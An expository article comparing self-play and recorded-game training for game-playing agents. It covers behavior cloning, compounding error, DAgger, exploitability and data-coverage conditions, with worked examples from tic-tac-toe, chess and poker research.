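# Training game-playing agents on self-play or on recorded games: how the choice affects strength

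## Where an agent's training games come from

A game-playing agent is a program that chooses moves in a game such as chess, Go or poker. Most strong agents learn much of their play from example games. An agent can generate these games by self-play, in which the agent, or copies and earlier versions of it, plays every side. Alternatively, it can learn from recorded games, a fixed set of finished games played by people or other programs. Which method produces the stronger agent depends on the game, the records, what "stronger" means, and what the agent learns to predict from each game. Comparisons often omit this last factor.

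### Positions, policies and equilibrium

In tic-tac-toe, a position is the set of marks on the board together with whose turn it is. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. In modern agents it is usually a neural network. Game theorists call much the same thing a "strategy". A value function estimates the expected result from a position, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0.

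Say X opens in the centre and O replies in the middle of a side. That reply is a mistake, because X can take a corner, forcing O to block, and then take another corner that makes two threats at once. The position after O's reply is therefore worth 1 to X if X continues well, and less if X fills squares at random. A position's value always depends on how play continues. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on games and machine learning, therefore includes the policy in its notation and writes the value as *V*<sup>π</sup>(*s*), the expected result from position *s* when the policy π picks the moves.

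X can find the win by search, which means looking ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move. In tic-tac-toe, a program can follow every line to the end and work backwards, taking the best outcome for itself on its own turns and assuming the worst on its opponent's. Chess and Go are far too large for that, so programs look only part of the way ahead and use a value function to evaluate the positions where they stop.

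People mostly compare players by Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two ratings predicts the score. In the usual formula, a player rated *R*<sub>A</sub> scores an average of 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>) points per game against a player rated *R*<sub>B</sub>. A lead of 200 rating points predicts a score of about 76%, and a lead of 400 about 91%.

Suppose O always answers a centre opening on a side square. The best response to O, meaning the strategy that scores most against that fixed opponent, opens in the centre and wins every time. Against a careful O, the same opening only draws. When both players are faultless, every game is a draw and neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which is called a Nash equilibrium. In games where players move at the same time or hide cards, equilibrium play often has to be random. The standard example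 is rock-paper-scissors, where every throw loses to some other throw. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also uses this example.

Exploitability measures the flaw in O's play. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines a player's shortfall as *v*\* − *v*(π, *b*(π)), where *v*\* is the result under equilibrium play and *b*(π) is the best response to the policy π. In tic-tac-toe *v*\* is ½, so the careless O, which scores 0 against its best response, has a shortfall of ½. If the same player never errs as X, its shortfall in that seat is 0, and averaging over the two seats gives an exploitability of ¼. For a pair of strategies, exploitability is also called the Nash gap, though some papers report the sum over players rather than the average.

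### Who chooses the moves

*Learning to Play Board Games using Temporal Difference Methods* (Wiering, Patist and Mannen, 2005) describes three ways to supply a learner with games: the learner plays itself, plays a good opponent, or watches others play. These methods differ in who picks the moves, and this determines which of the learner's mistaken preferences are ever shown to be wrong.

In self-play, a tic-tac-toe learner that rates the side reply highly will make that reply as O. Eventually, playing X, it will happen upon the double threat and lower its estimate of the reply. This can take a while, because its opponent has learned no more than it has and the first games are close to random. But the games get harder as the learner improves, which Plaat counts as a main reason why self-play learns fast.

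A stronger opponent punishes the side reply immediately. The learner still chooses half the moves, so it tests its own preferences, but only against one style of play. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent trained only against a fixed baseline program beat that program by an average of 14.5 goals to 0.1, but lost to an agent trained with self-play by 14.3 to 0.7. Training had produced something close to a best response to the baseline, which can be a poor strategy against other opponents.

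An agent that learns by watching recorded games doesn't choose any of the moves. If the experts in the records never reply on the side, the records contain no game in which that reply loses, and the agent may go on preferring it. Wiering and colleagues see this as the main drawback of watching. The advantages are that the games are good from the start and that no computation is needed to generate them. Wiering and colleagues calculate that if a program must evaluate 1,000 positions to choose each move, learning from existing games saves 99.9% of the computation. When they tried all three sources of games in backgammon, watching was the slowest way to learn.

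In self-play, an agent that updates its policy from its own results gets evidence only about moves it still makes. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) point out in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that once a move's probability reaches zero, no later result can restore it. In their chess experiments, self-play without a penalty to keep the policy varied collapsed onto a single opening line.

### What the network learns to predict

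Whichever of the three sources a position comes from, a network can learn to predict the move the player made, the game's final result, or a strong program's evaluation of the position.

Predicting the move is behavior cloning, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, describe as standard supervised learning from observations to actions. The procedure is short:

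1. Take a position *s* from a record and let the policy assign probabilities to the legal moves.
2. Adjust the network to make the recorded move *a* more probable, by reducing the loss −log π(*a* | *s*).
3. Repeat over the whole store of games. In play, choose the most probable move or draw one at random from the probabilities.

The result of the game never enters. A blunder that lost on the spot counts for as much as the move that won.

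Offline reinforcement learning uses the results too, and tries to learn from recorded moves which ones did better, without playing any new games. One simple version learns a value function:

1. Go through a recorded game and shift the estimate for each position towards the estimate for the next one: *V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α[*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)], where α is a small step size. The last position takes the actual result.
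2. Repeat over many games, until *V* separates positions that tended to lead to wins from those that tended to lead to losses.
3. In play, look at the position after each legal move and choose the best.

An agent that learns the value of moves from recorded games can prefer a move that the recorded player passed over, whereas a clone, which only learns to imitate the player, has no basis for doing so. But the agent can't test that preference by playing the move. The same update rule can be used wherever the games came from, and Wiering and colleagues applied one rule to both self-play games and games between experts.

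The self-play loop adds the missing check. In the form that Plaat describes:

1. The current network plays a batch of games against itself, with search to improve each move.
2. The program stores every position with the move that the search chose and the final result.
3. The network trains to predict both, and the new network plays the next batch.

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind trained without human games, played against itself in batches of 25,000 games and simulated 1,600 continuations to choose each move. Training the network on these games looks a lot like behavior cloning, except that the network learns to imitate the agent's own search, which improves as the network does.

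The word "imitation" can be ambiguous because it is used for training on both human games and self-play. *Chessformer* (2026) presents a network design for chess and trains it on human games to predict the move a person made, producing a model called Maia-3. The open-source project Leela Chess Zero trained the same design on self-play data to predict the final results and how often the search had visited each move. Miłosz and colleagues reasonably call that imitation too, since the network copies a search. But the training used no human games, and the copied moves come from a player that had already improved through self-play.

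Training data can also combine human games with an engine's evaluations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million human games on the online chess site Lichess, discarded the players' moves, and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, label each position. They compared three targets on a small network: Stockfish's value for every legal move, its value for the position, and its single best move (behavioral cloning). Accuracy on chess puzzles was 83.3%, 77.5% and 65.7%, respectively. These scores are weak evidence against cloning, because the first target supplied 15.3 billion labels in the largest training set and the other two about 530 million each. When Ruoss and colleagues gave all three the same amount of data, they found that quantity explained most of the gap.

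Puzzle accuracy is also an unreliable measure of playing strength. Miłosz and colleagues fine-tuned one network on puzzles alone. It made the largest tactical gains in their study but lost roughly 260 Elo points, enough to lower its expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 18%.

People use "imitation" in chess to mean at least three kinds of training, each with its own limit. A network trained to copy club players' moves also learns their mistakes. A network trained on Stockfish's evaluations is unlikely to do much better than Stockfish, as Ruoss and colleagues say. When a network learns to copy its own search, the limit rises with every batch of games. A result about one kind is weak evidence about the others, and if studies of all three were pooled, the apparent strength of training on recorded games would depend mostly on which studies were included.

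Two value functions can disagree about the same position. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) compares two in chess. One is learned from human games and estimates the expected result if humans play on from the position. The other is Stockfish's estimate, which stands for near-perfect play. A position can be a theoretical win that a human is unlikely to convert because it requires finding six difficult moves. An agent trained on the results of human games learns the first value function.

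### Human records and program records

Human records mix players of very different ability. Most games on Lichess come from the middle of the range, so Maia-3's developers resampled them to give every skill level equal weight. They also discarded moves made under time pressure, which are noisier. An earlier model, Maia-2, takes the players' ratings as an input, in 11 categories from below 1100 to 2000 and above. According to *Playing Dumb* (2026), Maia-2's objective is to match human play at the chosen level, including mistakes. Copying mistakes makes sense if the aim is to predict people, but an agent meant to be strong will learn a lot of bad chess if it is trained to imitate an unfiltered database.

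Players of equal strength also differ in style. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes "behavioral fingerprints", habits that a player shows consistently in similar positions, whether or not the moves are good. *Amadeus* (2026) cites work that identifies players from their moves alone. A single policy trained on everyone's games has to spread its probability over these habits. Maia-3, a recent and strong model of this kind, matches the human move 57.1% of the time.

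A program with fixed settings plays more consistently than people do, and it can produce as many games as someone will pay for. It can also evaluate moves that nobody played, whereas a human game record shows only what one person did in each position. These evaluations can be added to human games too. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to score every legal move in positions from human games, so "human data" is a poor description of their dataset. The scoring took about 8,864 days of computing on a single machine. Consistency also has a drawback, because a program with a blind spot will repeat the same error throughout its records, with no other player to contradict it.

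### What counts as a good agent

The most common measure is strength against a known pool of opponents, usually as an Elo rating. Timbers and colleagues stress that match results give only a relative ranking, which can change with the population of players. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network earned a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans but 2299 against bots. They offer three possible reasons: humans resign lost positions and bots do not, the two pools rarely play each other and so their ratings may not be comparable, and bots may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. A rating earned against humans is therefore on a different scale from one earned in a tournament between engines.

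Strength can also mean resistance to an opponent who looks for weaknesses. Exploitability measures this, and *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses it because tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents. Timbers and colleagues give an example from Leduc poker, a tiny poker variant. A learning agent lost 0.72 units a game to a near-equilibrium player, which looks bad but not hopeless. However, best responses to the agent won 4.78, summed over both seats, slightly more than the 4.74 won by best responses to a player choosing at random.

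In large games nobody can compute an exact best response; heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em has around 10<sup>160</sup> decision points. Researchers instead freeze the agent and train an opponent to beat it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did this for Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The trained opponents won about one unit a round against a version of Solly with only 10,000 steps of training, and steadily less as its self-play continued. Such results are lower bounds on exploitability, since a better opponent might win more. A strong chess agent that loses to one very clever line is as exploitable as an agent that always resigns, so Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring how much training it takes to find the exploit.

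Which source ranks higher can depend on how the agents are tested. In the board game Diplomacy, *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) compared an agent trained by supervised learning with agents that reinforcement learning had improved further. Two of the improved versions were harder to exploit under a quick test, but the order was no longer clear when each agent faced the best exploiter found for it.

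In cooperative games, where an agent has to succeed with human partners, training on recorded human games can produce a stronger agent than self-play. Carroll and colleagues explain why with two small game trees. In the competitive game, the agent assumes its opponent will play optimally and expects 3 points, but the human errs and the agent gets 7. In the shared-payoff game, the agent assumes the human will follow the best joint plan, worth 8 points, but the human errs and both get 1. An agent trained only by self-play can therefore do very well against human opponents but badly with human partners.

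Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Self-play agents scored very well when paired with copies of themselves, but with a simulated human they struggled to match even a plain behavior clone. The simulated human was also a clone, trained on different games from the same collection, which probably inflated the plain clone's scores. In a study with 60 real people, an agent trained by reinforcement learning alongside a human model beat the self-play agents on three of the five kitchen layouts and roughly tied with the better of them on the other two. The study did not include the plain clone, so the evidence for its advantage over self-play comes only from simulated partners.

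A clone is not automatically a good teammate, either. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), clones playing the cooperative card game Hanabi followed human conventions closely but generalized poorly. They scored substantially higher with a stronger partner that had started from human data and then trained further by reinforcement learning without losing those conventions.

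## How copying errors add up over a game

A behavior clone trains on positions that the recorded player reached, but in play it has to move in positions that its own earlier moves led to. These are the same positions as long as it copies the player perfectly. After one mistake, it may reach positions unlike any in its training games, where it is more likely to make another. The mismatch between the two sets of positions is called distribution shift, and the resulting run of mistakes is called compounding error. How much these mistakes hurt the clone's results depends on how the game is scored, and the best-known result on compounding error concerns a kind of scoring that chess and Go don't use.

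### A cost on every step

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss from cloning can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a task lasts *H* steps, each step can cost up to 1, and the clone departs from the expert with probability ε per step in the positions that the expert visits. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short version of the argument:

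1. The clone makes its first mistake at step *t* with probability ε(1 − ε)<sup>*t*−1</sup>.
2. In the worst case it never finds its way back and pays the full cost on every step from *t* onwards, which is *H* − *t* + 1 steps.
3. Multiplying the two and adding up over all *t* gives at most ε[*H* + (*H* − 1) + … + 1] = ε*H*(*H* + 1)/2, which is of order ε*H*². The total also can't exceed *H*.

With ε = 1% and *H* = 40, the exact sum is 7.2 lost steps. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the clone would lose 0.4 steps. Doubling the length to 80 steps raises the loss from 7.2 to 25.3 steps, about three and a half times as much.

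This fits a racing game, one of Ross and Bagnell's two test problems, where a car that leaves the track can keep losing time until the end. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight, meaning that some tasks do show quadratic growth.

### Only the result counts

A chess player receives a score of 0, ½ or 1 only at the end of the game. The payoff range *R* is therefore 1 however long the game lasts, and no sequence of mistakes can lower the score by more than 1.

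If the expert and the clone play the same opponent in two parallel games with the same luck, the games are identical until the clone first departs from the expert. If it never departs, the results are identical too. The expected loss is therefore at most the chance of any departure multiplied by *R*. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves this inequality in general form. The chance of any departure is 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>*H*</sup>, which is at most *H*ε, so this bound grows at most in proportion to the length of the game and levels off at *R*.

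If the clone makes 40 moves in a game, with a 1% chance of a serious error on each, the chance of at least one serious error is 1 − 0.99<sup>40</sup>, or about 33%. (The simpler *H*ε gives 40%.) If the expert scores 50% against some opponent, the clone could score as little as 17%, a drop of roughly 275 Elo points. Over 80 moves, the chance of a serious error rises to 55%. Keeping it below 5% over 40 moves would require the clone to make a serious error no more than about once in 780 moves.

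The example is slightly inexact because it counts only serious errors, while the argument requires that the clone never depart from the expert at all. Even a harmless departure matters, because the 1% error rate was measured in the expert's positions. Suppose the clone chooses a sound sideline and, after 20 moves, reaches a type of position that is rare in the records, where its rate of serious errors is 5%. Its chance of making at least one over the whole game rises from 33% to 71%. In a game scored only at the end, errors compound because an early departure raises the error rate later on, even if the departure itself does no harm.

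### Asking the expert about the learner's positions

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Collect games played by the expert and train a first policy to copy them.
2. Let the current policy play, and store the positions it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which move to make in each of those positions, and add the answers to the dataset.
4. Train a new policy on everything collected so far, and go back to step 2.
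5. After enough rounds, keep the policy that does best on held-out data.

The learner still makes mistakes, but the dataset gradually fills with the positions those mistakes lead to and how the expert handles them.

How much this helps depends on recoverability, which is how much a single wrong move lowers the expected result if the expert takes over afterwards. Let *u* be the largest such loss. The proof starts with a game played entirely by the expert and replaces the expert's moves with the learner's one at a time, from the first move onwards, with the expert playing any moves that remain. Each replacement changes the expected result only by the difference in value between the learner's move and the expert's, which is zero if they choose the same move and at most *u* otherwise. Over *H* replacements, the total loss is at most *uH*ε, where ε is now the learner's error rate in the positions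 it reaches itself.

A driver who drifts towards the verge can usually steer back, so *u* is small and the loss grows linearly instead of quadratically. Recovery is harder in board games. O's careless side reply in tic-tac-toe turns a draw into a loss, which lowers O's score by ½ even if a perfect player takes over at once. In chess a single move can lose a won game, so *u* is 1, and the formula for DAgger becomes *H*ε, the same as for cloning. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *How to Guide Your Learner* that the recoverability assumption holds only when every suboptimal action does little damage, which is often untrue where mistakes are dangerous.

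The formula understates how well DAgger can do, because *u* is the harm done by the worst mistake available, while the handover argument counts only the harm each disagreement does. A sound move that differs from the expert's does no harm, and a learner trained with DAgger has examples for the positions that follow, whereas a clone that makes the same move may have none.

A fixed set of recorded games can't supply the answers that step 3 needs, because it contains the expert's moves only in positions that arose in the expert's games. Outside the opening, even a large chess database will rarely contain the exact position that the learner has reached. A human expert could provide the missing moves, though slowly. An engine can provide them for any position, but the learner is then consulting an expert and no longer learning from records alone.

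Self-play with search has much the same structure as DAgger, with the agent's own search in place of the expert.

### How many games a clone needs

The bounds so far assume a given error rate, but in practice a developer has a given number of games, and the error rate depends on what the agent learns from them. Much of the later disagreement about cloning comes from confusing these two starting points. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that a clone trained on a single expert run loses nothing on the example Ross and Bagnell used to show quadratic loss. The example shows what a policy with error rate ε might lose, not that cloning would produce such a policy.

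Rajaraman and colleagues therefore asked how much any learner must lose, in the worst case, after *N* expert runs of *H* steps in a task with |*S*| possible states. When every step is scored, the loss is of order |*S*|*H*²/*N*, and plain cloning achieves this rate if the expert always makes the same choice in the same state. No learner can beat the rate, even if it acts for *N* runs itself and can ask the expert what to do in every state it visits. In the worst-case task, it loses because it doesn't know what the expert would do in states that never came up, or where each action there leads.

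Expert queries can't help with every task, but they can help with tasks where mistakes are recoverable. Liu and colleagues cite later work showing that DAgger has a better guarantee than cloning on these tasks.

It also helps to know where each action leads. For an expert that doesn't randomize, Rajaraman and colleagues found a method that uses this knowledge to bring the loss down to order |*S*|*H*<sup>3/2</sup>/*N* or better. In board games, the rules alone don't give a program this knowledge, because the next position in which it has to move also depends on the opponent's reply.

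For chess or Go these formulas are useless as numbers, because |*S*| is astronomically large. A neural network has to generalize from the positions in the records to others. Foster and colleagues analyzed that case and found that the number of games a clone needs doesn't have to grow with the length of the game at all. Their result has four conditions:

- Training minimizes the logarithmic loss, −log π(*a* | *s*), which is the standard choice for behavior cloning.
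- The total payoff stays within a fixed range *R*.
- One network with shared parameters chooses the moves at every stage of the game, so that longer games don't call for a larger class of policies.
- That class contains the expert's own policy.

For an expert that always plays the same move in the same position, the loss is then at most 8*R* log(2|Π|/δ)/*n* with probability 1 − δ, where *n* is the number of recorded games and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from. *H* doesn't appear in this bound, and ten times as many games cut it to about a tenth.

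This is consistent with the 40-move example. The logarithmic loss summed over a game is the negative log-probability of the player's whole sequence of moves, so training fits the distribution of entire games. The chance of a departure anywhere in a game falls in proportion to 1/*n*. Longer games also contain more moves to learn from, so the error rate per move falls as *H* rises, and the product *H*ε stays constant. Rajaraman and colleagues got a different result because they assigned a penalty to every step and allowed a separate, unrelated policy for each one, so the learner has to learn *H* policies instead of one.

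Foster and colleagues also proved that under these conditions no method of querying the expert improves on cloning on every task, but they constructed some tasks where querying helps. In one, the expert's first move follows a very complicated random pattern, but the second move is simple and can repair any damage from the first. A clone has to learn the complicated move, while DAgger can get it wrong and learn the repair.

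If the expert sometimes plays different moves in the same position, as any pool of human players does, the loss generally falls only in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of recorded games. Halving the loss therefore takes four times as many games.

### Experts that the network can't copy

Strong game programs usually meet the first three conditions, but the fourth is doubtful because a network that chooses moves instantly may be unable to represent the policy of a player who calculated for ten minutes, or of an engine that searched millions of positions.

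Foster and colleagues avoided the problem in their own experiments by giving the clone the same network design as the expert. With the payoff range held fixed, longer episodes barely hurt the clones of a simulated walking robot or of an agent for the Atari game BeamRider. In a third task, closing brackets in the right order, the loss grew with length, apparently because longer strings require a more complicated expert. Chess is probably more like the bracket task than the walking task, because long games reach endgames that short ones don't.

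*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that error again depends on game length when the fourth condition fails. Even if some network in the class is close to the expert, training that adds up a loss for each move can select one whose error is larger by a factor proportional to the game length *H*. The same data would in principle be enough to avoid this, but the method that does so takes too much computation to be practical.

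Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, saw something similar in simulated walking robots. Their experts had access to the full state of the simulator, while the learners had only the last few observations, so they couldn't always tell what the expert was reacting to. As episodes grew from 50 to 450 steps, with total reward scaled to the same range, the clones' loss rose strongly and the DAgger learners' loss rose less. Since Foster and colleagues had found little such growth in similar tasks, Song and colleagues suggest that compounding error comes mainly from the learner's inability to represent the expert, and less from a shortage of data. This seems plausible, although it rests on a comparison between two sets of experiments.

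If an agent is bound to make some mistakes in copying, a larger collection of recorded games won't by itself stop those mistakes from adding up. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* that such a learner has to interact with the environment, which for a game-playing agent means playing games.

Some of the more pessimistic results about behavior cloning don't carry over to board and card games. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that in physical control, where an action can be off by any small amount, the loss can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in stable systems. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes the problem as less severe when states and actions are discrete, as they are in chess,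 Go and most card games.

### Why a move-prediction score is not an error rate

Developers usually report how often a clone predicts the recorded move. The chess clone Maia-3 fails to do so 43% of the time but still plays reasonable chess, because most of its mismatches aren't blunders. Using 43% as ε would therefore overstate the loss in strength. It would put *H*ε at about 17 over 40 moves, in a game where nobody can lose more than 1 point. At that rate, the chance of matching a human on all 40 moves would be about two in ten billion.

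A clone that predicts recorded moves well can still play worse than one that predicts them badly. In tic-tac-toe, suppose the recorded O always answers a centre opening in the top left corner. A clone that always answers in the bottom right never matches that move, but it loses nothing because all four corners are equally good. Another clone that plays top left 90% of the time and on a side otherwise scores 90% for prediction, but loses to a competent X in one game out of ten on average.

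The recorded player may also blunder, and the clone then gets a better prediction score for copying the blunder than for finding a better move. AlphaGo Zero's network predicted human moves less accurately than a network trained on human games, but it played better Go. A more useful measure would be a strong engine's estimate of how much value each of the clone's moves loses in positions the clone itself reaches.

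Mistakes in the records also affect how much data a clone needs to learn to play as the expert would without them. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert whose move is replaced by a random one with probability η. In the worst case, the number of recorded games needed grows by a factor of about (1 − η)<sup>−(*H*+2)</sup>, where *H* is the number of moves in a game. For 40 moves, this factor is only 1.5 when η is 1%, but 84 at 10% and about 12,000 at 20%. It becomes large once η is well above 1/*H* (2.5% here), when most games contain a mistake. If the learner can query the same unreliable expert in positions from its own play, the growth is polynomial instead of exponential.

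One set of experiments suggests that the success of querying an expert depends on how the learner chooses its steps. A small network was trained to add 31 numbers step by step, learning from an expert that had a 20% chance of going wrong at each step and produced only noise after its first error. Cloning the expert taught the network nothing. A standard method of querying the expert also failed, even after more than a million interactions, because it drew the learner's steps at random. A version in which the learner always took its most probable step reached perfect accuracy. With a reliable expert, cloning was the fastest method.

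Human mistakes are harder to filter out than this kind of noise. If one O player in ten replies on the side, a clone that always plays its most probable move won't copy the error. But if most players of a given strength fall for the same trap, the most probable move is the blunder, and the recorded moves alone don't show that it is one. Sriraman and colleagues acknowledge that without assumptions about the mistakes, it can be impossible to tell what the error-free expert would have played. When they don't know the noise in advance, they assume it is spread over many moves, but human mistakes in chess are rarely spread out that way.

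### The opponent in the bounds

In the argument with two parallel games, the expert and the clone faced the same opponent. All the bounds for cloning make a similar assumption, that the environment responds to each move with the same probabilities in training and in play. In a two-player game, most of that environment is the opponent, so the error rate ε applies only against opponents who behave like those in the records. If a new opponent leaves the recorded lines, the clone can reach unfamiliar positions without making a single copying error.

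In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) prove that the damage can be as large as the scoring allows, up to a constant factor. In the game they construct, an expert recommends actions to a group of players, and a learner copies those recommendations exactly in every state the group visits. The learner does as well as the expert while everyone follows the recommendations, but one player can deviate and reach a state that isn't in the demonstrations. The expert knows how to respond there, while the learner has no example to copy. The deviating player can therefore gain more against the learner than against the expert, and the difference is proportional to the game's length, *H*, when every step carries a payoff. Even unlimited recordings of the expert wouldn't help, because the missing state would never appear in them.

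*Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) shows that cloning can still come close to a Nash equilibrium if the expert has a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do. Rock-paper-scissors and poker have no dominant strategy. For games without one, *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) presents algorithms that reach an approximate equilibrium with a manageable number of questions to the expert, who must again be available to answer them.

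## Which positions the training games must contain

Playing a game well includes answering bad moves. Good players rarely make bad moves against each other, so their games may not show how to answer them. An agent that learns from these games can lose to an opponent who plays worse than anyone in the records. Coverage means how well the training games include the positions and moves needed to learn good play.

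*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a proof that offline reinforcement learning on a single-agent task, such as finding a way through a maze, needs records that cover just one optimal policy. The agent only has to know the positions along a good route because it has no opponent trying to push it off that route, as it would in a game.

### A two-move example

In a simple example game, the first player chooses between two moves, L and R. L ends the game in a draw, worth 0. After R, the second player has three replies. One wins for the second player, so the first player gets −1, and the other two lose, so the first player gets +1. R is a bad move against anyone who knows the winning reply, and experts always play L.

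A clone trained on expert games learns to play L as the first player, which is correct. But its training games don't contain the position after R, so it doesn't learn how to reply to R as the second player. If it chooses among the three replies with equal probability, an opponent who plays R gets (−1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1/3 on average. Adding more expert games doesn't help, because they all consist of L.

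The clone is safe if it finds the winning reply to R at least half the time. If it finds that reply with probability *p*, R is worth 1 − 2*p* to the first player, which is zero at *p* = ½. Guessing evenly among the replies gives *p* = ⅓, so R is still profitable against a clone that guesses.

This gap may hardly affect the clone's rating. If 2% of opponents play R, the clone rates about 9 Elo points below a player who always finds the winning reply. But against an opponent who always plays R, the clone scores 33% instead of 100%.

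Games between weaker players would help here. Suppose club players sometimes try R, and their opponents find the winning reply 40% of the time and play each of the two losing replies 30% of the time. A clone that samples its reply from these probabilities is still exploitable, because R is worth 0.2 against it. A clone that always plays the most common reply would choose the winning one. Offline reinforcement learning would choose it even if very few players had found it. Games between weaker players can therefore be better training data than the strongest available games, especially for a method that learns from results.

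### What an offline learner needs

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, studied two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, with a finite number of positions and moves and with payoffs in the records. They found that the records must have unilateral coverage, which means that, for some Nash equilibrium, they include every position and move that can arise when one player keeps to the equilibrium and the other does anything.

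In the example, the equilibrium consists of L and the winning reply to R. Unilateral coverage requires games with L and games in which the opponent answers R with the winning reply. It doesn't require games with the losing replies, which occur only after both players have made a mistake.

Cui and Du proved that this condition is sufficient and that no weaker one is. Their proof uses two small games that differ in a single payoff. Both players choose at the same time, the row player wants a high number and the column player a low one:

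| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a2 | 0 in one game, 1 in the other | 0.75 |

The records contain plenty of examples of every pair of moves except a2 with b1. The equilibrium is a1 with b1 if the payoff for that missing pair is 0, and a2 with b2 if it is 1. Both equilibrium pairs are in the records, so the learner has seen equilibrium play in either game, but it can't tell which game it is in. If it mixes evenly between the moves on each side, it has a Nash gap of 0.25 in both games, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller gap. Cui and Du note that the result also holds when the players take turns, as in chess.

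Unilateral coverage requires far fewer games than recording every possible one. In chess, with 30 legal moves per turn and 40 turns for each player, there are about 10<sup>118</sup> possible games. If one side always has a single fixed reply, only about 10<sup>59</sup> remain, counting the games needed for each side. That is still far more than any database can hold, even allowing for different move orders that lead to the same position, so no collection of chess games literally satisfies the condition.

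The condition is also necessary only in the worst case. In *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*, Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023) proved a guarantee that can hold even when the records don't meet the condition. If the records lack an opponent's best departure from the equilibrium but include one that is nearly as good, the learner loses only a little accuracy. This helps in games such as chess, where several moves often punish the same weakness.

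A developer can't easily check any of this. Chen and Zhang (2026) point out in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* that the condition is circular, because one has to know the equilibrium to judge whether the records are good enough to find it. Researchers have nevertheless kept extending the condition. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as necessary and sufficient beyond two-player zero-sum games, and *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026) uses a version for games in which players hold private information.

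### Clones of equilibrium players

A clone has less to go on than an offline reinforcement learner, because it ignores the results. *Learning Equilibria from Data* gives a bound on how exploitable it can be, assuming that the records come from players at a Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. With probability 1 − δ,

Nash gap ≤ *C* · 8/(1 − γ)² · √(|*S*||*A*| log²(2|*S*|/δ)/*N*),

where *N* is the number of recorded games, |*S*| the number of positions, |*A*| the largest number of moves available to a player, and 1/(1 − γ) roughly the length of a game. Four times as many games halve the bound if *C* stays the same.

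*C* is a concentrability coefficient. For each position, divide how often it comes up when an expert faces a best response to the clone by how often it comes up in the records. *C* is the sum of the two players' largest ratios. If an expert plays R by mistake once in 1,000 games, while the clone's best opponent plays it every time, the ratio for the position after R is 1,000. Even with 3,000 recorded games, there is a 5% chance that R never appears. If the experts never play R, *C* is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

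The same paper proves that in some games, every method of learning from a fixed set of expert moves leaves a Nash gap of at least 1/(1 − γ), even with unlimited records and full knowledge of where every move leads. However, the theorem assumes that the learner doesn't have the payoffs. A chess program has them, because the rules determine who has won, so it can search the position after R and find the winning reply. The theorem limits what an agent can learn from expert moves alone, which matters most where the refutation is too deep for search to find.

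Cloning can fail even if the ratio is small when measured with best responses to the experts, who are not exploitable, instead of best responses to the clone. *Learning Equilibria from Data* suggested that cloning should work well in this case, but the L and R game is a counterexample. The only best response to an expert who knows the winning reply is L, so this ratio takes its lowest possible value, yet the clone is exploitable.

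Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, settled the question with a very similar three-position game. One player can move to a position that equilibrium play never reaches. The move is irrational against an expert, who would exploit it, but it works against a learner who has never seen the expert's reply. The relevant coefficient is therefore *C*<sub>max</sub>, which covers best responses to every possible policy, including bad ones. Freihaut and colleagues proved that in the worst case any method needs at least on the order of *C*<sub>max</sub>/ε² recorded games to reduce the Nash gap to ε. Cloning needs a number proportional to *C*<sub>max</sub>²/ε², so a cleverer way of learning from the same expert moves can't improve how the number grows as ε shrinks.

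They also tested cloning in a race between two players on a 3×3 grid, where the first to reach a corner wins. The clone's exploitability levelled off above zero however much data it had, though it levelled off lower when the records mixed several equilibria, which together visited more positions. Exploitability kept falling when they still used ordinary cloning but changed the games, so that one player explored the grid against an expert and the learner cloned the expert's responses.

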